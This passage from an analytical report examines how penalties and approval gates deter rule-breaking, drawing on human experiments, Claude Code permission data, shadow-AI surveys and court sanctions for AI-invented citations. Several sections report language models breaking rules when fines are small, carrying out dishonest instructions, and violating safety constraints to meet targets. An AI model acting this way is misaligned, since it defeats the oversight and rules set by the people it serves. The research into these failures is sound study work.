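These games are simpler than real workplaces. An inspection always reveals the truth, the sums are small, and a participant who breaks a rule can lose only money. Most importantly, an inspector can't mistake an approval given without checking for a real review. The experiments support the claim that people respond to penalties they face themselves, provided that somebody can prove the offence.

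### A fine that increased lateness

Outside the laboratory, a penalty can increase the behaviour it is meant to reduce. Gneezy and Rustichini (2000), in *A Fine Is a Price*, counted the parents who collected their children late from ten private day-care centres in Haifa, Israel. After four weeks, six of the centres introduced a fine of 10 shekels, then a little under $3, for a delay of ten minutes or more. The other four changed nothing. At the centres with the fine, the number of late parents roughly doubled over the next few weeks. The six centres dropped the fine after twelve weeks, but lateness stayed at the higher level.

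In the model of a single decision, a fine can't increase lateness, because it adds p·F to the cost of breaking the rule. Here p was close to 1, since the staff could see who was late. Gneezy and Rustichini offered two explanations. The first is that before the fine, parents didn't know what would happen if they kept arriving late, and perhaps feared something worse, such as losing their place. They learned from the fine the worst that was likely to happen. The second is that parents who had felt guilty about keeping a teacher waiting may have begun to see the extra time as a service with a price. That price was low, since 10 shekels paid for only about half an hour of babysitting.

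The same thing could happen at an approval gate. Suppose the engineer in the earlier example feels that colleagues rely on a proper review, and would give up $1.80 rather than let them down. Added to the $0.50 of avoided harm, this outweighs the $2 cost of reviewing, so the engineer reviews without any penalty. The organisation then introduces a $50 penalty and detects 1% of bypasses, which adds an expected penalty of $0.50. If putting a price on bypassing halves the sense of obligation, the engineer's reasons to review add up to only $1.90, and the engineer stops reviewing. A penalty above $60 would restore compliance. If engineers react as the parents did, withdrawing the $50 penalty might not.

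Ten day-care centres in one city can't establish how common this effect is. The fine was also small, and the result gives no reason to think that a fine of 500 shekels would have made more parents late. The laboratory games had less goodwill to destroy because stealing or shirking had a stated price from the start. The danger is greatest where people already comply for other reasons and the new penalty is too small to replace those reasons.

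*Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (Okamoto, Erol and Erol, 2026) looked for the same effect in 12 language models, each acting as a company's purchasing assistant with an environmental rule to follow. The cheapest supplier that met the rule cost $2,400 more than the cheapest one that didn't. In one version the fine was also $2,400, but an audit was unlikely, so the expected fine was less than the extra cost. An assistant that only minimised costs would break the rule in this version, as it would if there were no fine.

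When the rule was a firm command with no mention of a fine, ten of the twelve models complied every time. Mentioning a small fine made no difference to five of the twelve, but Gemini 3 Flash's compliance fell from 100% to 34%. It returned to 100% when the fine was large and an audit likely. With a more neutral wording of the rule, the small fine lowered compliance by at least 30 percentage points in five models. Each percentage is based on at most 25 trials, so the exact figures are uncertain. The models' similarity to the parents may not be much evidence about people, since the models learned from human writing about fines and penalties.

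Compliance also rose sharply when the assistant learned that another company had paid a fine. Under weak enforcement, it went from 8% to 92% in one model and from 12% to 80% in another. News that a company had escaped an audit lowered compliance, but the drop was statistically significant in only two models. For human reviewers, the comparable measure would be to publicise cases in which the organisation caught someone, though these results don't show whether reviewers would react as strongly.

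### Passing on the decision and the blame

Penalties also affect who makes the decision. In *Shifting the Blame*, Bartling and Fischbacher (2012) put participants in groups of four. The first player could split 20 points equally, giving everyone 5, or unequally, giving the first two players 9 each and the other two 1 each. The first player could also hand the choice to the second, who gained just as much from the unequal split. One of the two players who stood to lose could then pay to punish the others.

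When the first player chose the unequal split, that player received most of the punishment. When the first player delegated the decision and the second player chose the unequal split, the second player received most of the punishment. Delegating therefore protected the first player while leaving a good chance of the same profit. The participants understood this, and about 55% of first players delegated when they could be punished, compared with about 17% when they could not.

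A manager who sends every risky action to a reviewer is in a similar position. The manager still wants the launch to go ahead, but if it goes wrong, somebody else approved it. In the model, adding the reviewer moves part of s from the manager to the reviewer, and a harsher penalty for harm makes the move more attractive. So managers may want an approval gate for reasons unrelated to its catch rate, and may see little need to give the reviewer enough time.

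The reviewer may be blamed even without any real power to prevent the harm. In a follow-up, *Shifting the blame to a powerless intermediary* (2013), Oexl and Grossman let the first player delegate to someone who could choose only between two unfair splits. The first player still got less punishment than for choosing an unfair split directly, and the intermediary got more. A reviewer is in a similar position if they have a few seconds for each request and a manager who overrules every refusal. Penalising that reviewer would satisfy the people harmed without changing what gets approved.

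Delegating to a machine raises a further problem, because people ask for things indirectly that they wouldn't do themselves. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, published in Nature, used a task in which participants report die rolls and earn more for higher numbers. Reporting a 6 after rolling a 2 is a lie that pays. When people reported their own rolls, about 95% were honest. Others had a machine report for them, and their honesty depended on how they instructed it:

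| How the participant instructed the machine | Share who stayed honest |
|---|---|
| Wrote explicit rules for what to report | About 75% |
| Set a goal between accuracy and profit | 12–16% |

A third group chose examples for the machine to learn from, and they also cheated more than people who reported for themselves. A person who gives the machine a profit goal gets the same lie as one who writes explicit rules, but doesn't have to spell it out.

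A strict cost–benefit model has trouble explaining the 95% figure, since lying earned money and carried no penalty. Most people seem to have a moral reluctance to lie themselves, and vague delegation reduces it. An approval gate could restore that reluctance by showing the person the specific action before it happens, but only if they read it. Somebody who suspects that an agent is cutting corners may prefer to approve without reading. Shorter prompts wouldn't help much in that case, because the person isn't rubber-stamping to save 90 seconds.

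Köbis and colleagues also tested whether agents would carry out dishonest instructions. Human agents usually refused when the instructions were fully dishonest, while the language models usually complied. Explicit prohibitions tied to the task reduced this compliance but generally didn't eliminate it. The models dated from 2023 and 2024, so the rates for current systems could be quite different. The findings about the participants' own behaviour are less likely to be out of date, but misreporting a die roll for a small payment is very different from approving a risky change to a company's servers.

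### AI agents under performance targets

AI agents given performance targets sometimes break rules without being told to. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 models in simulated workplaces where a target conflicted with an ethical, legal or safety rule. When the operator stated the target without insisting on it, AI judges found deliberate violations in 0% to 56% of runs, depending on the model, and in more than 20% of runs for ten of the models. The researchers built every scenario to create a conflict, so these figures don't estimate how often violations occur in ordinary use. Claude Opus 4.7 had no violations, but its true failure rate across scenarios of this kind could still be up to about 9%.

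## Usage records and surveys of workers

The most detailed records of everyday work with AI agents come from Claude Code. In August 2026, Anthropic reported that users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans it submits for approval.

Users don't approve everything they are shown. They have more reason to read a plan than a permission prompt, because the plan determines many later actions and a bad one can waste hours of their time. Rejecting a plan is also a normal way to ask for changes, even when nothing in it is dangerous. Most permission prompts cover a single routine command, which seldom needs revising.

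### Standing permissions

Many users have changed their settings to see fewer permission prompts. According to Anthropic, 62% have either used the mode that skips permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" on a shell command, and 25% of interactive sessions start in the mode that skips checks. In June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a standing rule that lets some shell commands run without asking, and that share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. Anthropic also reports that 5% allow every shell command and another 43% allow any program in a language such as Python, which gives the agent almost the same freedom. If these are shares of all active users, nearly everyone who wrote a rule wrote a very broad one.

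The figures overstate harmful bypass. Someone who once clicked "don't ask again" for a harmless command counts towards the 62%, and a session without checks may run on an isolated machine where there is little to damage. But a standing rule still applies after the circumstances that justified it change. For example, a user who allows all Python programs while tidying a test folder also allows them when working on customer data the next month.

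Salerno and colleagues warn that repeated approvals may reflect fatigue, so software shouldn't treat them as evidence of a stable preference. They also cite an experiment by Yan in which 113 people supervised a simulated day of agent actions. Policies the participants wrote stopped less overreach than either approving actions one at a time or leaving review to an AI model.

Users also grant agents more freedom as they gain experience. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*, published in February 2026, analysed millions of interactions with its agents. New users approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, and users with 750 or more sessions did so in over 40%, according to a summary in jc-aiwiki's *Measuring agent autonomy*. The rate at which users interrupted the agent also rose, from 5% to about 9%. Experienced users may have switched from approving each step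 to watching for trouble. Watching can stop a mistake that unfolds over several minutes, but not a single command that deletes a database.

Part of the rise may have little to do with growing trust. Anthropic cautioned, in a passage reprinted in The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), that the default setting then required approval for each action, so some users were probably changing it to suit themselves. Also, people who reach 750 sessions like the product and may have been more trusting from the start.

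Comparable records from other developers are scarce. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) instead examines 290 reports of problems with how agents handled files. Weak user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those cases the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt gave too little information to judge, with some cases counted under both. For example, a prompt may ask to run a setup script without showing its contents. According to the paper, users turn on automatic approval because they would otherwise have to answer hundreds of prompts in a session.

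The 80 cases make up 28% of the reports, close to the 25% of Claude Code sessions that start with permission checks off. The similar shares give no sign that sessions without these checks go wrong unusually often, though the comparison is rough because the products differ and many failures go unreported.

### The price of an interruption

Anthropic found that auto mode users among its Team and Enterprise customers ship about 25% more pull requests (bundles of code changes submitted for merging). For the engineer in the worked example, who earns $80 an hour, 25% more output is worth $160 a day, or $1.60 for each of the day's 100 approval prompts. Clicking "approve" takes only seven cents' worth of time per prompt. The rest could come from the agent sitting idle while it waits for an answer and from the engineer losing focus on other work.

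If an unread approval costs $1.60, rubber-stamping costs the engineer $2.10 per request, including a $0.50 share of the harm. Removing the gate still costs $2.00, even with a $150 penalty and a 1% chance of detection. This changes the earlier comparison, and the engineer would remove the gate.

However, $1.60 is probably too high, because these users chose auto mode. Suppose half of a company's developers submit 12 pull requests a month and half submit 8, whichever mode they use. If three quarters of the faster group adopt auto mode but only a quarter of the slower group do, its users average 11 and everyone else averages 9, a 22% gap even though auto mode has no effect. Teams with good automated tests might also be more productive and more willing to adopt it. Following the same developers before and after they switch modes would remove some of this bias, and assigning the mode at random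 would remove most of it.

The number of pull requests doesn't measure value either. A colleague still has to review each one, so some of the time saved at the prompt may be spent on review, which may not be thorough. Salerno and colleagues cite research by Gao and others in which pull requests written partly by AI merged faster and drew fewer recorded comments and reviews than those written by people alone.

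### Telling rubber-stamping from justified approval

Careful reviewers might also approve 97% of requests, though Anthropic takes that approval rate as a sign that many users click through reflexively. If one request in 1,000 is dangerous, a reviewer who refuses every dangerous request and no others approves 99.9% of all requests, while someone who approves everything without reading approves 100%.

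Dangerous actions also seem to be rare. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that, in tests, the classifier blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions from the company's own staff, and Anthropic counted those blocks as false alarms. Users reject a larger share of prompts, 3%, presumably because they also turn down actions that are safe but unhelpful.

The trend is slightly more suggestive, because the approval rate has risen from the 93% reported in that earlier post. As users exempt routine commands, the remaining prompts should include more that deserve refusal, and the users who approve most readily may have switched prompts off altogether. Both changes should lower the approval rate. Declining attention could explain the rise, but so could better models that propose fewer bad commands, or a different way of counting prompts.

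Review times would help to separate the explanations. A user can recognise a familiar command in one second but cannot read a forty-line script that quickly. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) had a similar problem with their survey of developers in *From Delegation to Action Approval*. Completion times for 379 of the submissions fell into a fast group and a slow group. The researchers modelled the two groups statistically and discarded the 251 submissions completed in under 13 minutes, a cutoff close to the time at which a submission was equally likely to belong to either group. An organisation could look for the same two groups in its approval times, preferably comparing requests of similar length.

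Ten planted dangerous requests are enough to tell a good reviewer from a poor one. A reviewer who catches 90% of dangerous requests will stop at least six of the ten more than 99% of the time, while one who catches 13.6% will do so less than 0.1% of the time. If one request in 200 is planted, an engineer who reviews 100 requests a day will see ten planted ones in about 20 working days.

Later harm matters most, but it takes the longest to appear and is hard to compare. Anthropic used an AI model to look for serious harm that users hadn't explicitly asked for, such as deleting rows from a production database, in sessions that its safety systems had flagged in May and June 2026. Such harm occurred in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

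Those percentages don't account for how often each kind of session gets flagged. Suppose the safety systems flag 1% of manual sessions and 3% of auto mode sessions. Out of 100,000 sessions of each kind, 63 manual sessions and 72 auto mode sessions would contain serious harm, so auto mode would look slightly worse. Even a real difference in harm wouldn't prove that people had approved commands without reading them, because a careful reader can also approve a dangerous command by mistake.

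In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 61% of the developers who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote also said they often approved at least one type of agent action without looking closely. These developers check the code, which their colleagues will see, but pay less attention to actions whose effects may never appear in it.

Developers who knew of security or privacy incidents, or of worrying practices, approved without close review more often than those who didn't. This may be because heavy users hear of more such cases and also face more prompts. The 203 respondents came from social media, referrals and a paid survey panel, so the 61% may not hold for developers in general.

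### Unapproved AI tools at work

Employees who use AI tools without permission bypass a different gate, their employer's approval of the tool. Estimates of how many do so vary widely, partly because the surveys ask about different things. Butler (2026), in *Shadow AI in government*, reports that 27% of government professionals use AI tools their organisation hasn't sanctioned. Human Resources Director's *Unsanctioned AI use outpaces employer guidance, data shows* covers a survey of 1,020 employees in which 76% used tools they had found themselves. Many of them may have broken no rule, since 52% said their employer supplied no AI tools or only free public ones. SC Media reports that 80% of AI tools at work run without oversight, but that is a share of tools, not of workers.

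The best evidence comes from *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025), a survey of more than 48,000 people in 47 countries, including over 32,000 workers according to Melbourne Business School. The consultancy KPMG helped pay for the research, but a team at the University of Melbourne conducted it independently. Almost half of the employees who used AI said they had broken their organisation's policies on it. About half had uploaded sensitive company information or copyrighted material to public AI tools, although roughly three in ten of those had done so only rarely. Two thirds had relied on AI output without evaluating it. The survey ended in January 2025, so current figures could be quite different.

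Uploading was most common where the employer had banned generative AI. There, 67% of employees who used AI had done it, compared with 56% where a policy guided its use and 33% where there was no policy. Gillespie and colleagues suggest that bans may be ineffective. But the percentages cover only people who use AI, and a ban probably persuades the more cautious employees to stop.

Suppose 60 people at a firm use AI and 20 of them (33%) upload sensitive data. The firm then bans AI, 36 people stop using it, and 16 of the remaining 24 (67%) upload sensitive data. The rate has doubled, although fewer people are uploading. Firms may also ban AI because their workers are already uploading sensitive data.

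Press reports tend to make such findings sound more certain. TechRadar's *Shadow AI becomes a massive enterprise liability* stated that two in three office professionals had used AI tools they "knew" their employer didn't permit. In the original, PagerDuty's *66% of Office Professionals Have Used AI Tools or Services at Work* (2026), the figure covers only those who had used AI for work, and they *believed* the tools weren't allowed. A research firm surveyed 1,250 people outside IT roles at companies with annual revenue of at least $500 million. PagerDuty sells software to IT departments, and its chief technology officer used the results to recommend "proven platforms that offer governance and automation at scale".

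### Managers and frontline staff

Several surveys suggest that senior people are more willing to take risks with AI than their staff. In one by BlackFog (2026), 69% of presidents and C-level executives believed that speed matters more than privacy or security, compared with 37% of people in administrative roles. BlackFog surveyed 2,000 employees of British and American organisations with more than 500 staff, and 49% of these respondents used AI tools their employer hadn't approved. The company sells software that stops data leaks, so it benefits when companies worry about these risks.

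The 69% and 37% appear again in Teramind's *The Shadow AI Behavior Report* (2026), with several other figures identical to BlackFog's. Teramind, which sells employee monitoring, doesn't name BlackFog as the source. The two surveys are almost certainly one, though Human Resources Director's *Shadow AI governance gap is widest among senior leaders, report finds* (2026) later presented them as separate surveys with a similar pattern. Teramind's *Your Approved AI Tools Are the New Governance Blind Spot* (2026) credits the company's findings to 300 security executives and outside data, but security executives couldn't have supplied the answers of frontline employees.

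Other surveys also found more use of unapproved AI tools among senior staff. *UK senior leaders more likely to use Shadow AI tools* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports research from the company TrustedTech in which 62% of senior leaders in Britain used unapproved tools, against 31% of employees below decision-maker level. A survey by the news site Cybernews found that 93% of American executives and senior managers used them, against 59% of all respondents, according to Journal of Accountancy's *Lurking in the shadows*.

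These comparisons may partly reflect how much each group uses AI, since people who use it every day have more chances to break a rule. Gillespie and colleagues controlled for frequency of use and still found that higher earners broke AI policies more often. But income explained only about 3% of the variation, and it is an imperfect stand-in for seniority. Managers probably break AI rules more often than their staff, but by less than the gap between 69% and 37% suggests.

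In the model, a gap can arise because an hour saved by a highly paid person is worth more to a firm, and because senior people may expect less trouble if someone finds out. In the PagerDuty survey, 81% believed leaders at their company had different AI rules or were treated differently under them. Managers also benefit when their teams work faster. MarketingProfs reports that 57% in the Cybernews survey said their direct manager knew about and supported their unapproved AI use. An employee with such a manager has little reason to fear the official penalty.

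### What workers give as their reasons

Most of the stated reasons concern compliance cost. TechRound describes a survey of more than 5,000 science and technology professionals by SThree, a staffing company rather than a security vendor. Together with the answers that BlackFog and PagerDuty collected, it covers several of the model's variables:

| Variable | What workers reported |
|---|---|
| Compliance cost (c) | 60% thought unapproved tools worth the security risk if they sped up work or helped meet deadlines (BlackFog); 17% in the UK would struggle to meet deadlines without them (TechRound) |
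| Error rate and harm (q, H) | 81% of UK tech workers said they understood the dangers (TechRound) |
| Detection probability (p) | 21% thought their employer would "turn a blind eye" if work was finished on time (BlackFog) |
| Penalty (F) | 48% of those who had used tools they believed were barred had faced formal consequences, such as a warning (PagerDuty) |

The 48% covers all of a person's breaches, so the risk of punishment for each breach can be much lower. If someone uses a barred tool 100 times and each use carries the same risk, a 48% chance of at least one punishment means a risk of about 0.65% per use. If the punishment is a warning that feels as bad as losing $100, the expected penalty is about 65 cents per use, slightly less than the value of saving 30 seconds for someone who earns $80 an hour.

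The table omits the borne share because these answers don't show who workers expect to pay for a leak. Workers who know the dangers and use the tools anyway may expect to bear little of the loss themselves, or they may believe that accidents happen to other people.

AI training doesn't seem to be enough to prevent misuse. Gillespie and colleagues found that 63% of employees with AI training used AI inappropriately or complacently, compared with 46% of those without it, and the difference remained after they controlled for frequency of use. Trained employees were also more likely to evaluate AI output critically. Perhaps training makes people more confident about deciding which rules matter.

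Some reasons fit the model less well. In the BlackFog survey, 63% thought it acceptable to use AI without oversight if the company provided no approved option. For these workers, compliance means doing without AI, which could be far worse than a few minutes' delay. In the Melbourne research, 48% worried about being left behind if they didn't use AI at work. They may be in the same position as the two competing firms. And 56% had used AI tools without knowing whether they were allowed to, so they could hardly have weighed the penalty.

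Workers may also overestimate how much time they save. Wu and colleagues cite a study in which experienced developers believed AI had made them faster, although they took 19% longer to finish their tasks with it. That study tested tools from early 2025, and current ones are much better. Still, people decide whether to bypass a gate based on how much time they think they will save.

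## What court sanctions and regulatory audits show about deterrence

Court records show which penalties judges imposed, not just what workers say about penalties in surveys. The best-documented cases of professionals skipping a required check involve lawyers who filed citations invented by AI. Under Rule 11, a lawyer who presents a filing in US federal court certifies, after a reasonable inquiry, that existing law supports its legal arguments. The lawyer's signature is an approval gate because a lawyer has to vouch for AI-written text before it reaches the judge.

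### A $5,000 penalty in 2023

LaPosta cited *Mata v. Avianca* as a case of punishment after the fact, but it also involved rubber-stamping. Judge Castel found that Steven Schwartz had researched a passenger's injury claim against an airline using ChatGPT, which gave him cases that didn't exist. Schwartz wasn't admitted to practise in that court, so Peter LoDuca, a colleague of more than 25 years, signed the filing. LoDuca checked its flow and grammar but read none of the cited cases.

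The airline's lawyers soon reported that they couldn't find most of the cited cases. When Castel ordered copies, Schwartz wrote an affidavit for LoDuca, who, as far as the evidence shows, signed it without asking any questions. The affidavit came with excerpts that ChatGPT had also invented. Schwartz had already searched for the full text of one case without finding it, but he testified that he "just never thought it could be made up".

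In June 2023 Castel ordered the two lawyers and their firm to jointly pay $5,000 and to write to their client and the judges named on the fake opinions. He considered this sum "sufficient but not more than necessary" to deter these lawyers and others, Legal Dive reported. He also considered the publicity in deciding against a harsher sanction, according to Steptoe's *Judge Castel Sanctions Lawyers Who Submitted Fake Cases Generated by ChatGPT*. He found bad faith largely because of how the lawyers behaved after the airline questioned the cases.

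### The growth in recorded cases

Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, collects court decisions from around the world in *AI Hallucination Cases*. The list includes decisions in which the court found or implied that somebody relied on material invented by AI, plus a few in which AI use was alleged but not confirmed. It had 206 cases in July 2025, according to MPR News (2025), and 2,184 by 10 October 2026. Of these, 1,492 came from the United States, where people representing themselves accounted for 885.

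Vaquill, a company that sells legal data, used the downloadable file to count the US cases that involved a lawyer:

| Year | US cases involving a lawyer |
|---|---|
| 2023 | 4 |
| 2024 | 14 |
| 2025 | 207 |
| 2026, to 10 October | 361 |

One more case is undated, which brings the total to 587. Courts issued about 17 of these decisions a month in 2025 and about 39 a month in 2026.

### What the courts imposed

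Vaquill found a dollar figure for what the lawyer owed in 158 of the 587 cases (27%). The median was $3,000, and 69 were at least $5,000. The figures include both fines and awards of the other side's legal fees. Charlotin marked 116 cases (20%) as having led to a professional sanction.

Some of the cases without a penalty are unfinished. As of 8 May 2026, Charlotin's list included 15 US lawyer cases dated between 23 April and 6 May. Seven of them listed a monetary amount, from $1,000 to $17,200. In three others, the court had ordered the lawyer to explain the citations, so a penalty could still follow. Outcomes in the other five included warnings, compulsory training and a partly struck brief.

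Losing a licence or a fee can cost a lawyer far more than $3,000. Vaquill's *AI Hallucination Sanctions Tracker* describes 19 US matters, 13 of which involved a non-monetary measure. A Colorado lawyer who had falsely blamed an intern received a suspension of a year and a day and had to serve 90 days of it. The Ninth Circuit federal appeals court suspended two lawyers from appearing before it for six months, mainly because they had repeatedly denied using AI. Another appeals court refused to pay a court-appointed lawyer for his work on an appeal, even though he had promptly admitted the problem.

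The largest US total came from Couvrette v. Wisnovsky, a family dispute over an Oregon winery. The plaintiffs' lawyers filed three briefs with 15 nonexistent cases and a number of invented quotations. The judge, Mark Clarke, called it a "notorious outlier in both degree and volume", as ABA Journal's *Federal judge hands down $110K penalty against 2 lawyers for AI errors* reported. Vaquill's *Oregon AI Sanction* gives the breakdown:

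| Part of the total | Who owes it | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Fine for 15 fake cases at $500 each and 8 fake quotations at $1,000 each | Stephen Brigandi, lead lawyer | $15,500.00 |
| 85% of the defendants' related legal fees | Stephen Brigandi | $80,498.72 |
| 15% of the same fees | Timothy Murphy, local lawyer | $14,205.66 |
| Total | | $110,204.38 |

The fine was only about a seventh of the total, although OPB's *Oregon Supreme Court dismisses petition because of false AI-generated legal citations* (2026) describes the whole amount as a fine on one lawyer. Clarke also permanently dismissed the plaintiffs' claims. Murphy said he hadn't written, reviewed or signed the briefs. Clarke treated that lack of involvement as the violation, because the court's rules require a local lawyer to participate meaningfully in the case.

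Clarke took the prices per item from another Oregon court. In December 2025 the Oregon Court of Appeals (2025) had charged a lawyer $500 for each fabricated citation and $1,000 for each false quotation or statement of law. Clarke thought these prices might not deter anyone by themselves. "Attorneys weigh risks and rewards for a living," he wrote, and a lawyer who knew the price might decide that handing the research to a chatbot was worth it. The parents in Haifa seem to have reasoned the same way about the fine for lateness. Clarke therefore added the opponents' fees, which nobody can know in advance.

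A penalty also has to reach the offender. By 12 June 2026 Brigandi had not paid the $15,500, and Clarke had ordered him to explain why he should not be held in contempt. Brigandi later asked the court to drop the sanctions, saying he had never used AI. Clarke had found that one of Brigandi's clients probably used it to draft the briefs. If so, Brigandi, like LoDuca, approved text that someone else had produced.

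### Who gets caught

Most of the lawyers on record work alone or in small firms. Riana Pfefferkorn, in *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?*, looked up the lawyers in 114 US cases from Charlotin's list, decided between June 2023 and October 2025. Of their 129 firms and public offices, 50% were solo practices, 40% had 2 to 25 lawyers, and only two had more than 1,000.

These shares don't prove that small firms check less often. As Pfefferkorn notes, solo and small practices dominate the American legal profession, so they would account for many of the cases even if all lawyers were equally careless. Large firms make the same mistake. AEI's *A Ceaseless Struggle* mentions that Sullivan & Cromwell, a leading New York firm, apologised to a bankruptcy judge in 2026 for a filing with invented citations.

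Still, the reasons lawyers give suggest that checking is harder in a small office. Pfefferkorn, drawing on reporting by 404 Media, lists heavy caseloads, illness, caring for relatives, and reliance on junior staff or on lawyers at other firms. A solo lawyer with a deadline has nobody to take over the checking. In many of the cases, the lawyer also hadn't understood that AI tools could be wrong.

Five lawyers appeared in more than one of the 114 cases, and one of them appeared in four within 30 days. Courts usually rule months after a filing, so he may have submitted all four filings before anyone penalised him. A lawyer in Coomer v. Lindell is a clearer example of failed deterrence. A federal court in Colorado made him and his firm pay $3,000 in July 2025 for a brief with nearly thirty defective citations. In May 2026 it made them pay another $5,000 for a wrong citation in a later brief,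 and the judge doubted that human error alone explained the citation.

### Whether skipping the check pays

A judge seldom learns that a lawyer skipped the check unless the filing contains an error. The expected penalty is therefore q·p·F, rather than the p·F of the earlier bypass condition. Here q is the chance that the brief contains a fake citation, and p is the chance that somebody finds it and the court punishes the lawyer. If checking would catch every fake, and the lawyer cares only about the time and the penalty, skipping pays when

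c > q·p·F

Suppose a brief cites 20 cases and each takes six minutes to look up and read. At $200 an hour, the check costs $400. Suppose also that one AI-drafted brief in 20 contains a fake case, and that courts punish half of those. The median penalty of $3,000 then costs the lawyer an average of $75 per unchecked brief, so skipping the check saves $325. The penalty would have to exceed $16,000 to make checking worthwhile. Brigandi's penalty was $95,999. A six-month suspension would also be enough for a lawyer who earns $120,000 a year, because the lost income would be $60,000, or an average of $1,500 per unchecked brief.

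Only the penalties in this example come from court records. The other figures are guesses, and changing them can reverse the answer. For instance, a brief with five citations would take half an hour to check, and a $4,000 penalty would then be enough.

The lawyer's own estimate of q matters as much as the true value. Schwartz at first believed that ChatGPT couldn't invent a case. A lawyer who puts q at zero expects no penalty, however large the fine. Lawyers who read about sanctions can learn that AI invents citations and raise their estimate of q, even if the penalties themselves don't deter them. A fall in fake citations after a famous case could therefore reflect better information as well as deterrence.

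Better AI weakens the incentive to check, as it does at the engineer's gate. If only one brief in 200 contained a fake, the penalty would have to be $160,000 before checking paid, more than any US total on Charlotin's list. But skipping the check might be efficient for some briefs when fakes are that rare. In the Oregon Court of Appeals' *Williams v. Honl* (2026), the lawyers who filed the flawed brief had to pay $8,044 towards their opponent's fees. If that is the typical harm and one brief in 20 contains a fake, an unchecked brief costs the other side about $402 on average, almost exactly the cost of checking it. At one in 200, the figure is $40. Wasted court time and damage to the client's case would add to both amounts.

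The chance of detection is probably higher in court than at most approval gates, because the other side's lawyers read every brief looking for faults. They found the fake citations in both Mata and Couvrette. In inspection-game terms, their reward for a catch is large, since it can win the case and sometimes gets their fees paid. They have to read the brief anyway, so looking up a suspicious citation takes little extra work. Charlotin now offers an automated citation checker, which should make detection even easier.

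But the opposing side sometimes misses fake citations too. In Withers v. City of Aberdeen, a dispute over legal fees in Mississippi, lawyers on both sides cited invented cases. An opponent without a lawyer may have no easy way to check citations, and a judge may ignore a bad one without writing about it. In 2025 Charlotin suspected there were "many, many, many more" cases than he had found.

Courts also vary the penalty according to how the lawyer responds once the mistake is found. In Fletcher v. Experian, a federal appeals court ordered a lawyer to pay $2,500 and said it would probably have imposed less if she had accepted responsibility. The prospect of a lower penalty gives lawyers a reason to correct a mistake quickly, but it also reduces the expected penalty for skipping the check, at least for a lawyer who plans to apologise if caught.

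### Why a rising count doesn't settle the question

Several judges have concluded that the penalties are too low. In July 2025 a federal judge in Alabama wrote that reprimands and modest fines had not been enough to deter lawyers. In March 2026 the Sixth Circuit appeals court made two lawyers pay $15,000 each, on top of their opponents' fees, and declared that "smaller fines have plainly been inadequate". The number of recorded cases had risen, but that number is the product of three things: the number of filings lawyers prepare with AI, the share of those filings that contain a fake citation, and the share of the fakes that end up in a court decision. Sanctions are supposed to reduce only the share of filings with fake citations.

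The database can grow faster even when sanctions reduce the share of AI-assisted briefs that contain a fake. Suppose lawyers file 20,000 such briefs in one year and 5% contain a fake. Courts discuss 2% of these 1,000 bad briefs in writing, so the database gains 20 cases. The next year, sanctions have halved the error rate to 2.5%, but lawyers file 100,000 AI-assisted briefs, so 2,500 contain a fake. Opponents have also learned what to look for, and courts now discuss 10% of the bad briefs. The database gains 250 cases, more than twelve times as many as the year before.

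These numbers are hypothetical, but the recorded rise from 14 cases to 207 is about as steep. Social Science Space describes a statistical study that confirmed strong growth between May 2023 and mid-December 2025. We can't tell from such a trend which of the three quantities changed. A falling count would be just as ambiguous, because newer AI tools may invent fewer cases, or judges may tire of writing about them.

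People who represent themselves are a rough comparison group for lawyers, because they have no licence to lose and courts usually just warn them. In October 2025 Pfefferkorn counted 114 US cases involving lawyers and 160 involving people who represented themselves. A year later Vaquill counted 587 and 885. Lawyers' cases grew by a factor of 5.1, and the others by 5.5. If the threat of sanctions had increasingly restrained lawyers, their cases should have grown much more slowly, so the counts give little sign of a large effect. The comparison would mislead if lawyers took up AI faster during that year, or if opponents examined their briefs more closely.

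To calculate how often AI-assisted filings contain fake citations, researchers need the total number of such filings, including those nobody challenged, and that number is missing. They could draw a random sample of filings each month, check every citation with software, and ask the lawyers in confidence whether they had used AI. They could then compare the rate of fakes before and after a court announced a new penalty, and against the rate in a similar court that had announced none. Oregon's December 2025 schedule of penalties would be a good one to test this way.

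If one AI-assisted filing in 200 contained a fake citation and the penalty halved that rate, researchers would need about 9,400 such filings from before the change and another 9,400 from after it to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Software can check that many filings for citations to cases that don't exist, but misdescribed cases would be harder to find because someone has to read them.

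### A hiring law that waits for complaints

Fake citations are fairly easy to punish, because every filing has a signature and anyone with a legal database can show that a case doesn't exist. New York City's Local Law 144, which makes a bias audit the approval gate for an entire software system, is much harder to enforce. Since July 2023, it has barred employers from using certain software to score or rank job applicants unless an independent auditor has tested the software for racial and gender bias within the past year. Employers must also publish the audit and notify applicants.

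For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 student investigators examined 391 employers about five months after enforcement began. They found that only 18 (5%) had posted an audit and 13 (3%) had posted a notice. The study shows why nobody can tell from these figures how many employers broke the law. Some may not have used such software, and others may have sent notices by email, hidden the audit deep in a website, or decided that the law didn't apply to them.

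The last possibility arises because the law covers software only if it "substantially" assists or replaces human decisions. Under the city's rules, the software's output must be the only factor, count for more than any other factor, or overrule conclusions based on other factors. Two employers with identical software can therefore have different duties, depending on how much weight each gives the score. Consumer Reports' *New Research* notes that companies are essentially left to decide this for themselves. Applicants and researchers who find no audit on an employer's website can't see that weight. The study's term for this is "null compliance", meaning that the lack of a published audit proves neither compliance nor a violation.

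The penalty is $500 to $1,500 per violation per day, or up to $547,500 for a full year. But the city's enforcement depends on complaints, and the law gives applicants no right to sue under it. To complain, an applicant has to suspect that software rejected them, know about the law, and guess that it covers the employer.

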